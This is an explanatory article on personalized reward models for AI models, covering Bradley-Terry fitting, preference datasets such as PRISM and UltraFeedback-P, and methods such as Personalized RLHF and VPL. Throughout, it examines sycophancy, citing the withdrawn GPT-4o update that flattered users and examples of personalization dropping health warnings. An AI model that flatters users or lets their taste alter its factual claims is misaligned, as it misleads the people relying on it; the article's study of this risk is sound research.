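# Reward models that learn each user's taste in style, and the risk that they learn to flatter

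## Why one reward model cannot fit every user's taste

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT is a large language model (a program that predicts text) that its developers have trained further to answer people helpfully. Nobody can write down everything that makes an answer good, but most people can pick the better of two answers. So in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's choices between answers, fit a second model, called the reward model, to predict those choices, and then train the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

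A standard reward model gives an answer the same score whoever reads it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, observe that this treats the people whose choices train the model as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared judgment. That assumption works where most people would give the same verdict, but it works poorly for tone, length and layout, where two readers can want opposite things and neither is mistaken. A personalized reward model drops the assumption and learns from each person's past choices to score answers differently for different users.

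### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A reward model learns from preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a record of which one a person chose. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs, each evaluated by four judges. The prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One answer discusses factors to consider in 356 words, while the other says in 53 words that the choice comes down to personal preference.

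Developers turn such records into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired contests that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 and that also serves for rating sports teams. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, presents it as the standard basis for a reward model:

P(A over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A, and the sigmoid function maps any number to a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability, so a score is meaningful only relative to another score for the same prompt.

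For each pair, the training program computes a penalty, −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is close to zero when the chosen answer scores much higher than the rejected one and grows as the rejected answer's lead increases. The program then adjusts the reward model to make the sum of the penalties as small as it can. The purpose of the fitted model is to score answers that nobody has judged.

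The scores can steer an assistant in two ways, both of which appear in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026). A developer can train the assistant against them, or leave the assistant as it is and use best-of-n, which means drafting n answers and returning the one with the highest score. Training needs a brake, since an assistant that pursued the score alone could drift far from sensible text. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting assistant's habits. In the ideal case, Halpern and colleagues explain, the result is

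new probability of y ∝ starting probability of y × e^(β r(y))

where ∝ means "in proportion to" and β sets how hard training pushes towards high scores. A lead of g between two answers multiplies the odds between them by e^(βg). With a large β, even a small lead moves most of the probability to one side.

Commercial training combines several reward signals, and their relative weights matter as much as the signals themselves. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer among the things the company's reward signals are meant to measure.

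### What one score does to a divided audience

Suppose 60% of users always choose the short necklace answer and 40% always choose the long one. A single Bradley-Terry model has only one gap, g = r(short) − r(long), for all of them. The total penalty is smallest when sigmoid(g) equals the share of choices that went to the short answer, so g = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that, if nothing restricts the scores, the fitted probability for a pair in the training data is the fraction of judges who chose that answer, and the reward model amounts to a majority vote.

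The gap of 0.41 is accurate for the group as a whole but not for any user in it. It implies that each user picks the short answer 60% of the time, when each user actually picks the same length every time. It also ranks the short answer first for everyone, which is wrong for 40% of them. If users split evenly, the gap is ln(1), or zero, and the model learns nothing about length from thousands of confident choices. The error is also larger for the minority. The fitted 60% is off by 40 points for users who like short answers and by 60 for those who like long ones, and in a 90/10 split the errors are 10 and 90 points. Li and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in general, and that the minority fares worse as the majority grows.

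Training then widens the gap. Suppose an assistant starts out equally likely to write the short answer and the long one. With β = 1, it ends up writing the short answer 60% of the time, which matches the share of users who prefer it. With β = 5 it does so 88% of the time, and with β = 10, 98%. Best-of-n favours the short answer even when the gap in scores is small, because only their order counts. With four drafts, at least one is short in 15 cases out of 16, and the short one wins. Many developers also reduce each pair to its majority verdict before fitting, as Halpern and colleagues note. This makes a 60/40 split look unanimous, so the penalty keeps falling however far apart the two scores move.

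When there are more than two answers, a reward model may favour one that few users like best. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that, given unlimited data and a free choice of score for every answer, a Bradley-Terry fit over a mixed population ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders them by how often, on average, each beats the others. For example, suppose 45% of users prefer a terse answer to a medium one and a medium one to a long one, 45% have the reverse ranking, and 10% put medium first, then terse, then long. The medium answer wins 55% of its comparisons, the terse one 50% and the long one 45%. The reward model therefore favours the medium answer, though 90% of users prefer a different one.

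A comparison also doesn't record how much is at stake for the person making it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot that learns from its customers' choices. Most customers come from wealthy families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. The majority's preferences thus remove information, whereas in the necklace example they only made the answer shorter. Most users gain a little, but students who needed the grant to afford college lose a great deal.

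Judges often disagree in real data. Zhang and colleagues counted diverging preferences in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, a dataset of 12,000 pairs with three to five judges each. In small samples that they sorted by hand, verbosity contributed to 38% of the disagreements from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2, and format to 20% and 32%. (One disagreement could have several causes.) Reward models that they trained on these datasets nevertheless scored divided pairs about as decisively as pairs on which the judges agreed, even when the training data included every judge's label and not only the majority's. By the 60/40 arithmetic, the two responses in a divided pair should get similar scores. The models probably miss this pattern because they cannot reliably infer, from the text alone, whether people would disagree about a new pair.

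### A score that depends on the user

The remedy is to put the user into the formula. Write r(x, y, u) for the score of answer y to prompt x when the reader is user u. The Bradley-Terry model becomes

P(A over B | x, u) = sigmoid(r(x, A, u) − r(x, B, u))

and the data need one more column, the identity of the person who chose, as in PRISM, a collection of rated conversations from 1,500 people. All the pairs or ratings from one identified person form that person's preference history.

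Suppose, more realistically, that the 60% who prefer short answers and the 40% who prefer long ones each choose their favourite length nine times in ten, rather than every time. A personalized model can learn a reward gap between short and long answers of ln(9), about +2.2, for the first group and −2.2 for the second, and so predict 90% of choices correctly. Across both groups, the short answer wins 58% of the time, so a single model learns a gap of 0.32 and predicts 58% of choices correctly.

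Most people will never judge enough pairs of responses to train their own reward model, so practical methods pool data across users. *PAFO* (2026) notes that even a personalized reward model tends to learn the preferences of the largest group when it is trained on everyone's data. Its method for training fairer personalized rewards begins with further training on the minority's data alone.

Still, a pooled model can be a better starting point than its scores suggest. *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) reports experiments with federated learning, in which each participant trains on private data and the system combines only the resulting models. When groups with opposite preferences were the same size, the combined model did no better than chance before adaptation. After a few training steps on one participant's data, it outperformed a model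 trained centrally on data from that participant's own group. The paper's explanation is that averaging cancels the labels on which people conflict and keeps the distinctions they share. When the groups are unequal, this cancellation fails, so the combined model favors the majority and a few training steps are no longer enough to adapt it to the minority.

### Taste, opinion and fact

If averaging keeps what people share, a reward model could use a common component for accuracy and safety and a personal one for taste. Li and colleagues lean towards this split, considering it reasonable to assume uniform preferences about factuality and safety but undesirable to assume them about style. However, a preference pair does not show whether the user chose a response for its factuality, safety or style.

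A style preference is a liking for a tone, length, format or register that leaves the claims in an answer unchanged. For example, a woman with a cold asks whether antibiotics would help and gets two answers, both no, one two lines long and the other a page. She picks the shorter one. She can't be wrong about which style is better for her, because a style is good for her if she likes reading it.

Next she asks whether to skip a family party. One answer gives priority to the risk to her elderly relatives, and the other to her own wish to go. Her choice between the answers expresses a value or an opinion, and it is good evidence of what she cares about. An assistant that helps her plan her week should take it into account. But her choice does not show that she has weighed the two correctly, or that the assistant should hide the reasons on the other side.

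If a user chooses between an answer that says antibiotics cure colds and one that says they do nothing against viruses, her choice expresses a belief about fact. Antibiotics work or fail regardless of which answer she prefers.

A user's choice of an answer supports a claim only to the extent that she would have been less likely to make that choice if the claim were false. Someone who already believes that antibiotics work for colds will pick the answer that agrees with her whether or not it is true, so her choice is no evidence that they work. A pharmacist's choice is much stronger evidence. People do try to reward accuracy, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a person's judgment of an answer's correctness matched the same person's judgment of its overall quality almost perfectly. But people judge by the correctness they perceive, and errors can be hard to spot. Errors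 were involved in 14% of the disagreements sampled from MultiPref and 24% of those from HelpSteer2.

OpenAI ran into a version of this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, within days because the new version flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and the update combined several changes, so the effect of the ratings alone is unclear.

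A reward model that averages many users' choices overrides individual taste in style, but it offers some protection against factual errors. When one user rewards a false answer, the choices of better-informed users lower its score, but a misconception that most people hold is still rewarded. In a reward model that follows one person closely, even a rare misconception may go largely uncorrected, because hardly anyone else's choices count. Some choices also involve both style and content, as when the shorter answer is shorter because it leaves out a warning.

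### Sycophancy as inappropriate agreement

Researchers call the resulting failure sycophancy, but they define it differently. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits Sharma and colleagues with a popular definition, the tendency to favor answers that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) documents how much usage varies. In one case, two authors changed their term to "agreeableness bias" between drafts of the same paper.

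Many tests count how often an assistant agrees with the user, which penalises it for agreeing with someone who is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count only inappropriate agreement, which occurs when an assistant endorses what a user claims, wants or believes about themselves when it should have corrected, qualified or resisted it. Their method first labels the user's claim as, for instance, valid, invalid, unsupported or contested, with separate labels for matters of faith or value and for personal experiences that nobody else can check. It then judges the reply. Agreeing with a valid claim does not count as sycophancy, and attacking one is a separate mistake.

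Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded three large preference datasets and found that people chose the more validating answer more often than the less validating one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The gap was often largest where the user's claim was valid. So people in aggregate only mildly prefer agreement, and part of that preference is justified. But a personalized model learns from one person's history, and we can infer little about that from the aggregate.

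In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) separate sycophancy from style more sharply. They call an answer sycophantic only if three conditions hold: the user has given a cue, such as a belief or a self-image; the answer shifts towards that cue; and the shift damages the answer's epistemic integrity, meaning its grounding in evidence and its readiness to correct. A friendly tone or an adapted style does not count as a shift on its own. An answer with no false sentences can still be sycophantic if it praises without grounds or omits a correction. So far they have tried the rule on only 48 items.

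Under either definition, an assistant may be as brief, warm or formal as its user likes without being sycophantic. The danger is spillover, in which a learned style preference also changes what the assistant asserts, omits or concedes. If a user always picks short, kind answers, her choices are accurate evidence of her taste. The question is whether a personalized reward model can learn that taste and still score a short, kind correction above a short, kind falsehood when she is wrong about antibiotics.

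## Datasets that record each person's preferences

A personalized reward model can learn a user's taste in style only if the data include choices that depended on style and show who made each one. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) point out in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* that many public preference datasets don't identify the people who labelled them. Researchers have therefore either asked identified people to judge answers or invented users and computed their choices. The designers decide what invented users disagree about, and in one benchmark that includes how much honesty matters.

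### PRISM

PRISM contains ratings from 1,500 people, whom Kirk and colleagues recruited in late 2023 through Prolific, a website where researchers hire participants. They were born in 75 countries, and the British and American groups roughly match those countries' censuses on age, ethnicity and gender. All participants speak English, and the sample as a whole leans white, Western and educated.

Each participant first filled in a survey. They answered the usual questions about age, religion and education, briefly described their values, and wrote the instructions they would give an AI model about how to behave. They also used sliders to rate how much they cared about particular qualities in an answer. They largely agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness matter, with average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. Their scores for whether a model should reflect their own values varied widely,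 with an average of 54.

Kirk and colleagues then asked each person to hold six live conversations with language models: two about anything, two about something that mattered to them or represented their values, and two about something people in their community or country would disagree about. The participant typed an opening message, and up to four models from a pool of 21 answered it. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the researchers stored the rating as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't display it. The highest-rated model continued the conversation, giving two answers to each further message, and the participant rated both. At the end, participants scored possible reasons for their choice, such as the answer being well written, and wrote a few lines of feedback.

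Every rating has a pseudonymous ID, a code that links it to the same person's other ratings and survey answers without naming them. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that some risk of re-identification remains, because people talked about their religion, workplace disputes and intimate relationships.

PRISM contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated answers, or about five conversations and 46 rated answers per participant. To fit a Bradley-Terry model, a developer turns these ratings into preference pairs. Four answers to an opening message make six pairs, and each later message adds one. Conversations average 3.4 turns, so each yields about eight pairs, and each participant provides about 45, or fewer if some ratings tie. The pairs also overlap, since six of the eight compare the same four answers to one message. Each of the others compares two answers from the same model, which tend to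 be similar in style and content. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) considers PRISM too small to model individual participants effectively.

### Opinions mixed into the history

Two of the three types of conversation steer people towards values or controversy. Under the controversy instruction, participants were more likely to bring up abortion, gender identity and the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Under the values instruction, they talked about relationships, job searches and religion. Without either instruction, they asked about recipes, travel and popular culture. Kirk and colleagues describe the result as skewed towards subjective, values-driven and controversial dialogue, which they intended because they wanted to study disagreement between people and cultures.

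The focus on values and controversy is a drawback for learning a taste in style. Suppose a participant asks whether abortion is wrong, and rates a short, warm answer at 90 and a long, formal one at 40. If the short answer also sided with her, her ratings could equally reflect a taste for brevity, a taste for warmth or a wish for agreement. About 30 of her 45 or so pairs of answers come from conversations in which the researchers had asked her to discuss values or a controversial topic, and only about 15 come from open ones.

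Kirk and colleagues also compared the ratings of people who had written near-identical prompts. One cluster, on whether God exists, contains prompts from seven religious and seven irreligious participants. People's ratings still differed when they asked the same question, and on a question like that, some of the difference presumably comes from their beliefs.

PRISM also reveals little about taste in length. Kirk and colleagues didn't want length to sway the ratings, so they told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer. Most answers exceeded the limit, but the average was only 89 words, so participants would rarely have had to choose between a two-line answer and a page-long one. Longer answers, numbered lists and a closing question did raise ratings, while line breaks, refusals and phrases such as "As an AI" lowered them. Together these features explained only 6% of the variation in scores.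 Individual tastes could be much stronger, since opposite tastes cancel out in a regression over all participants.

Participants scored the reasons for their choices, but the scores bunch near the top of the scale, so they distinguish poorly between a choice about writing and a choice about values. The scores also correlate only weakly with what the same people had called important in the survey.

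### Several people judging the same answers

PRISM's participants write their own prompts, so two people rarely judge the same pair of answers, and differences between their choices may come from their prompts rather than their tastes. *Community Alignment* has more overlap between people. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), at least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts. People labelled the dataset in English, Italian, French, Portuguese and Hindi, and two-thirds of the comparisons are not in English.

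The main innovation in Community Alignment is how it generates the answers that people choose between. Language models tend to give much the same answer every time, which the paper calls algorithmic monoculture. If all the candidate answers are alike, a user who wants something different cannot show it. Community Alignment therefore uses negatively correlated sampling, which produces the candidates as a set so that they differ more than independent drafts would. The paper reports that diverse preferences are easier to learn from such sets. However, the answers may then differ in both viewpoint and wording, which makes it harder to attribute a choice to style.

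For 44% of the comparisons, people also explained their choice in their own words, which helps somewhat in separating style from content. One person liked an answer for its measured advice and for recognising that each child develops at their own pace. The second reason is about content, but "measured" could describe either the tone of the advice or the advice itself.

Reddit TL;DR is an older dataset with a narrower task, in which human judges picked the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. The public version includes a worker ID with each judge's labels, so researchers can treat the judges as users. Dong and colleagues use the five who labelled the most. These five differ in what they look for in a summary, though apparently not by much. A summary also has to match its post, so some of their disagreements may arise because one judge noticed an error that another missed.

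### Simulated users with built-in tastes

P-SOUPS, a synthetic dataset from 2023, comes closest to being about style. As Dong and colleagues describe it, its users hold opposite preferences on three dimensions: expertise, informativeness and style. Two options on each dimension make eight combinations, and a language model writes the answers by following prompts for different combinations. (Dong and colleagues' statistics list six users, perhaps one for each separate option.)

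Of these dimensions, only style clearly leaves an answer's claims unchanged. An answer for a beginner usually leaves out things an expert would be told, and a less informative answer contains fewer claims. A reward model trained on the choices of a user who prefers less information will learn to reward omissions.

Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *PersonalLLM*, didn't specify the tastes in advance. They took 10,402 open-ended prompts, collected an answer to each from eight strong language models, and scored all the answers with ten existing reward models. A simulated user u is a list of ten weights that add up to 1, and the user's score for an answer is the weighted average

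r(x, y, u) = w₁(u) RM₁(x, y) + … + w₁₀(u) RM₁₀(x, y)

where RM₁ to RM₁₀ are the ten reward models. For example, suppose that one reward model scores answers A and B at 2 and 1, and another scores them at 0 and 3. A user who puts 90% of the weight on the first model and 10% on the other gives A 1.8 and B 1.2, and so prefers A. A user who weights them equally gives A 1 and B 2, and prefers B.

Zollo and colleagues draw the weights at random, with a setting that controls how far users blend the ten models. At one extreme, each user's preferences nearly match those of a single reward model, and at the other, all users share the same average. With 1,000 users and moderate settings, one answer won a majority of the users' votes on only about half of the prompts. Persona prompting, in which a model judges answers on behalf of people described in words, produced much less disagreement, with one answer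 winning a majority on close to 90% of prompts.

PersonalLLM's simulated users differ in whatever ways its ten reward models differ. Zollo and colleagues analysed the users' choices and found that they tended to like educational answers and dislike very formal ones, in varying degrees, and that no general liking for length or bullet points explained the results. They had also looked for answers that varied in political viewpoint and culture but little in misinformation, so the users' preferences reflect opinion as well as style. Some of the differences may be quirks of a particular reward model that no person shares. Zollo and colleagues don't claim that their users represent human behaviour faithfully. They compare PersonalLLM to ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark that led to progress on real applications even though its categories are rather artificial.

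### Truth as one taste among others

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark called UltraFeedback-P. It is built from UltraFeedback, an existing dataset that gives each answer separate scores for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. Each simulated user judges answers by one of these scores and picks the higher-scoring answer. One version of the benchmark has four users, one for each score, and another has only two, one for helpfulness and one for honesty.

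Poddar and colleagues removed the pairs on which all users agree or have no preference, because those pairs can't show whether a reward model can tell users apart. In the two-user version, this leaves essentially the pairs in which the more helpful answer is the less honest one. The helpfulness user's preference history therefore consists of pairs in which that user chose the less honest answer. A reward model scores higher if it predicts those choices, and lower if it ranks the more honest answer first for everyone. A single reward model for both users gets about half of the pairs right, as expected when the users always disagree, while a model with a user latent gets about three-quarters right.

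UltraFeedback-P thus treats honesty and truthfulness as tastes that some users have and others lack, like a preference for short answers. That may be a reasonable way to simulate users who disagree when, as Poddar and colleagues note, realistic data from diverse people don't exist at scale. But real people who want help aren't asking for falsehoods. High accuracy on this benchmark is evidence that a method can infer a user's priorities from a few choices, but not that it would keep those priorities from affecting factual judgments, because the benchmark rewards methods that let them do so.

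### Users who differ in what they need to know

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, instead tried to hold general quality constant. Their benchmark has 2,830 questions, each from a different user, on the arts, lifestyle and society. The questions come from LaMP-QA, an earlier dataset that also includes users' past questions. Each question has a rubric of about five points that the user wanted an answer to cover. A language model wrote one answer to follow the rubric and another to avoid it, and the benchmark counts the first as preferred.

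Human raters scored the preferred and rejected answers from 1 to 5. On the personal rubric, the preferred answers averaged 4.8 to 4.9 and the rejected ones about 1.5. On factuality, the preferred answers averaged above 4.9 and the rejected ones between 4.5 and 4.8. Ma and colleagues conclude that both kinds of answer are good and that personal fit separates them, which is broadly right, although the preferred answers were also slightly more factual in all three subject areas.

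To test whether style revealed the preferred answer, Ma and colleagues trained simple classifiers on style alone. One used the frequency of function words such as "the" and "of", and another used features such as sentence length and punctuation. Neither exceeded 65% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers also had a language model reword every answer while keeping its meaning, and the accuracy of six reward models changed by about two percentage points at most. Because style alone isn't enough to identify the preferred answer, the benchmark is a good test of whether a reward model can tell what a user needs, but a poor test of whether it can learn how a user likes to be spoken to.

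Some of those needs aren't personal. The best reward model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 76% in its strongest subject area without any information about the user. Ma and colleagues attribute this to overlap between personal rubrics and common sense, as when a rubric asks for advice about talking to one's supervisor. When given the rubric, the same model reached 98% to 99%. The benchmark also has only one question per user, so it provides a record of what the user asked before but no preference history to learn from.

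### How much room a dataset leaves for personalization

Dong and colleagues propose ways to measure how much a dataset calls for personalization. They measure disagreement between users as the share of pairs on which any user disagrees with the others, and as the share on which at least 30% of users disagree with the majority. They also measure each user's consistency, meaning how reliably a person would make the same choice again, and look for minority users, whose choices match the majority's less than half the time.

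| Dataset | Users | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs with at least 30% dissent | Each user's agreement with the majority | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 | 100% | 98% | 51–59% | perfect, by construction |
| Reddit TL;DR | 5 | 49% | 27% | 81–87% | unknown |
| PersonalLLM | 8 | 87% | 16% | 33–93% | perfect, by construction |

Users in P-SOUPS disagree almost completely because its designers gave them opposite preferences. Dong and colleagues use a version of PersonalLLM in which eight reward models act as the users. These users disagree less, but one is clearly in the minority. The majority's choice matches that user's only 33% of the time, so a reward model that predicted the majority perfectly would be wrong about this user on about two pairs out of three.

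The consistency of TL;DR's annotators is unknown because measuring it requires asking the same person the same question twice. Dong and colleagues doubt that people are ever more than 90% consistent, and they cite research that found people less consistent when they don't feel strongly about the subject or when the two answers they are comparing are nearly alike.

Without a figure for consistency, it's hard to interpret disagreement. The five TL;DR judges could have identical tastes and still disagree often. If they all judged every pair, and half the pairs had an obvious winner while the other half were so close that each judge in effect tossed a coin, they would disagree on 47% of the pairs and split three to two on 31%, and each judge would agree with the majority 84% of the time. Those numbers are close to the real ones in the table, so the real ones don't establish that the judges' tastes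 differ, though they may well.

Dong and colleagues define the room for personalization as the gap between two levels of accuracy:

room for personalization = the user's consistency − the accuracy of a single reward model for everyone

A reward model can't predict a person's choices more accurately than that person would repeat them, so personalization can add at most the gap between the person's consistency and a single model's accuracy. In the earlier example, where users choose their favourite length nine times in ten and a single model predicts 58% of choices, the gap is 32 points. If the majority's choice stands in for the single model's prediction, the gap is 41 to 49 points per user on P-SOUPS, but only 3 to 9 on TL;DR, even if its judges are 90% consistent. When Dong and colleagues trained reward models on these datasets, personalization helped most on P-SOUPS, while almost every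 method did about equally well on TL;DR.

The measure doesn't distinguish between kinds of disagreement. UltraFeedback-P has a lot of room for personalization because its users disagree about how much honesty counts, and a dataset in which half the users believed that antibiotics cure colds would too. Room for personalizing style should be measured on pairs of answers that make the same claims.

### What it would take to isolate style

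Suppose that, for the woman with a cold, a short answer is worth s more than a long one, and the correct claim about antibiotics is worth t more than the false one. If every pair offers her a short false answer and a long correct one, the Bradley-Terry model can learn only the difference, s − t. If she picks each half the time, s − t is zero, but s and t might both be 0, meaning she cares about neither length nor correctness, or both be 3, meaning she cares a great deal about both. More pairs of the same kind wouldn't show which is true.

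A choice between a short and a long answer that make the same correct claim depends only on s, while a choice between a correct and a false answer of the same length depends only on t. A dataset for learning style therefore needs pairs that make the same claims in different wording. A dataset for detecting spillover also needs pairs in which style favors one answer and truth favors the other. This reasoning assumes that she values brevity equally whether or not she agrees with the answer. Researchers could test that by having her choose between short and long versions of a claim she accepts, and of one she rejects.

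Rewording, as Ma and colleagues did, is an easy way to produce such pairs. Someone would still have to check that each version keeps every claim and qualification, especially when one is much shorter than the other. The pairs would also need to vary more in length than PRISM's do, and to cover subjects people have no strong opinions about. If several people judged the same pairs, as in Community Alignment, differences between their judgments could not come from differences in the questions.

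Each person would also need to judge some pairs more than once, preferably weeks apart and with the order of the answers reversed. The choice between two answers that make the same claims is often close, and people are least consistent on close choices. A single choice therefore reveals little. If a user prefers short answers 70% of the time, ten judgments estimate that share with a standard error of about 14 percentage points, which makes it hard to tell her from someone with no preference or someone who prefers them 90% of the time. With fifty judgments, the standard error is 6 to 7 points. A typical PRISM participant's open conversations supply about 15 pairs, most of which differ in much more than style.

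## User embeddings and latent variables

Even when a dataset identifies who made each choice, a developer has to decide how the score r(x, y, u) should depend on the user u. Dong and colleagues, who compare eight methods, define two simple designs. One trains a separate reward model for each user on only that user's pairs. The other trains a single model on everybody's pairs and puts a user ID, such as "user 417", in front of every prompt.

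A separate reward model for each user keeps one user's taste from affecting another's scores, but few people judge enough pairs of responses to train one. A service with a million users would also have to train and store a million models.

A user ID avoids both problems, because one model learns from all the pairs. However, the label "user 417" contains no information about the person, so training has to link her taste to an arbitrary label and can store that link only in weights that all users share. The ID of someone with few pairs will probably have little effect on the score, and a new user's ID has no meaning until the developer retrains the model.

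### Personalized RLHF

Li and colleagues replace the ID with an embedding, which the model can learn more easily. An embedding is a list of numbers, like those a language model uses to represent each word or piece of a word. Their method, Personalized RLHF, adds a small component called a user model, which stores an embedding for each user. Training adjusts these user embeddings together with the language model, which reads a user's embedding as if it were a few extra words in front of the prompt. If users have also described themselves in writing, the system puts that text in front of the prompt too.

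An embedding of ten vectors for Llama 3 8B, one of the models that Li and colleagues used, comes to about 41,000 numbers per user. A full copy of the model has eight billion. Li and colleagues build the embedding from two parts:

e(u) = e₀ + o(u)

where e₀ is the same for everyone and o(u) is an offset for user u. A user the system has never seen gets e₀ alone.

To train both parts, the method counts each preference pair twice. If user u chose answer A over answer B, the penalty is

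−α log sigmoid(r(x, A, u) − r(x, B, u)) − (1 − α) log sigmoid(r(x, A, 0) − r(x, B, 0))

where 0 stands for an unknown user and α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. The first term rewards predictions that use the person's identity. The second is the ordinary Bradley-Terry penalty for a single reward model, so it teaches e₀ to predict the choices of people in general. Li and colleagues mostly set α to 0.5. When they set it to 1, which removes the generic term, accuracy for known users rose from 91.0% to 93.5%, but accuracy for unknown users swung wildly during training.

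Li and colleagues tested user embeddings on the Reddit TL;DR summaries. They kept the ten most active judges but overwrote their choices, so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter one. They trained the assistant directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model, and scored each answer by how much more likely training had made it. Without user embeddings, the model predicted 75% of the majority's choices and 25% of the minority's. With them, it predicted 89% and 94%. Both versions were right about 55% of the time for judges outside the ten, because the method treats anyone without a learned embedding as a generic user.

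Li and colleagues then had the assistant write summaries for each of the ten judges. For the three who preferred shorter summaries, it wrote empty ones, although the training data contained none. They consider this correct because, under the Bradley-Terry model, someone who always prefers the shorter of two summaries would give the highest score to one of length zero. But real people who like short answers don't want empty ones. Past some point, shortening an answer changes the claims it makes, and the length penalty doesn't account for where that point is.

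They also trained the method on PRISM, with GPT-4o as the judge. GPT-4o played each participant, using that person's survey answers and other ratings, and chose the personalized assistant over a standard one in 62% to 66% of comparisons across 76 conversation turns from 20 people. In a larger test with 70 people, the rate was 65%, even when the assistant had only the learned embeddings and no written description of the user. Ties counted as wins for both sides, so these rates overstate the advantage somewhat.

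One of Li and colleagues' examples shows why a model is a questionable substitute for the participant. Someone who wanted the assistant to be a friendly listener wrote that drinking alcohol is not a sin. In PRISM, this person had chosen an answer warning that heavy drinking can cause health problems and accidents. The personalized assistant left out the warning, said that views differ between cultures, and asked whether the user wanted to say more. Li and colleagues consider this answer the best fit for the user and call the chosen one preachy. Whether drinking is a sin is a question of values, so the new answer does not agree with anything false. Li and colleagues describe the change as one of tone, but it also removed health advice.

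They suggest that e₀ can be understood as what people have in common on matters such as factuality and safety. That may often be true, but the penalty doesn't require it. The shared part learns whatever helps to predict most people's choices, including popular styles and popular misconceptions. The offset learns any consistent difference between a user's choices and most people's. If one user keeps choosing answers that say antibiotics cure colds, the penalty falls when her offset raises the score of such answers.

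### Variational Preference Learning

Personalized RLHF learns a user's offset by training on that user's pairs, so adding an offset for a new user requires more training. Poddar and colleagues instead train a network to estimate a user's taste from a handful of choices. Their method, Variational Preference Learning (VPL), adapts the variational autoencoder, a model that compresses data into a few numbers and then reconstructs it from them.

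VPL first uses a pretrained language model to convert each answer, together with its prompt, into a vector. Each pair in the user's history becomes two vectors, one for the chosen answer and one for the rejected answer. A small network called the encoder merges the two vectors into a summary of the pair. An attention layer then combines the summaries of all the user's pairs and learns how much weight to give each one.

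The output is a probability distribution over the user latent, with a mean and a variance for each of its 512 or 1,024 numbers. The distribution should be wide after a few uninformative choices and narrow after many consistent ones. To score a new answer, VPL draws a latent z from the distribution, attaches it to the answer's vector, and feeds both to a second network, the decoder, which outputs r(x, y, z). *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025), which reimplements VPL, sets the variance to zero during evaluation so that a user's scores don't vary between draws.

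Suppose the latent z is a single number and the decoder scores a short answer 2z higher than a long one with the same claims. If a user picks the short answer in nearly all of eight pairs, the encoder might output a mean of 1.1. The gap is then 2.2, and the model predicts that she will choose the short answer 90% of the time. For a user with the opposite record, the mean would be −1.1 and the prediction 10%.

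Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to maximise

average of log sigmoid(r(x, A, z) − r(x, B, z)) − β × KL(q(z | history), p(z))

The first term is the likelihood term, which is high when the latent helps to predict the user's choices. The second subtracts the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far q, the encoder's distribution for this user, is from p, a prior that is usually a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. With that prior, the divergence for a single number with mean μ and variance σ² is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). It is zero if the encoder returns the prior, and 0.92 for a mean of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Because the penalty grows as q moves away from the prior, it discourages the encoder from memorising quirks of a few choices. With β at 1, the whole expression is a lower bound on the log of the probability of the choices averaged over all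 possible latents, which would take too much computation to calculate exactly.

Poddar and colleagues list β as 0.0 in their main language experiments. Unless that figure is rounded, the divergence had no effect there, and nothing stopped the encoder from being overconfident about a user. They guarded against memorising in another way, by repeating each training pair four or eight times with a different sample of the same user's other choices each time, so the encoder had to reach a useful conclusion from any of them.

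### Putting users on one scale

The scores that VPL learns can differ greatly in scale between users. If someone always prefers short answers, the training loss keeps falling as the gap between her scores for short and long answers widens, so training keeps widening it. This is a problem when a developer trains one assistant for all users, because the users with the largest scores influence it most.

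Poddar and colleagues' solution is to replace each score with the average probability that the user would prefer this answer to others in a comparison set:

rescaled r(A, z) = average over B of sigmoid(r(A, z) − r(B, z))

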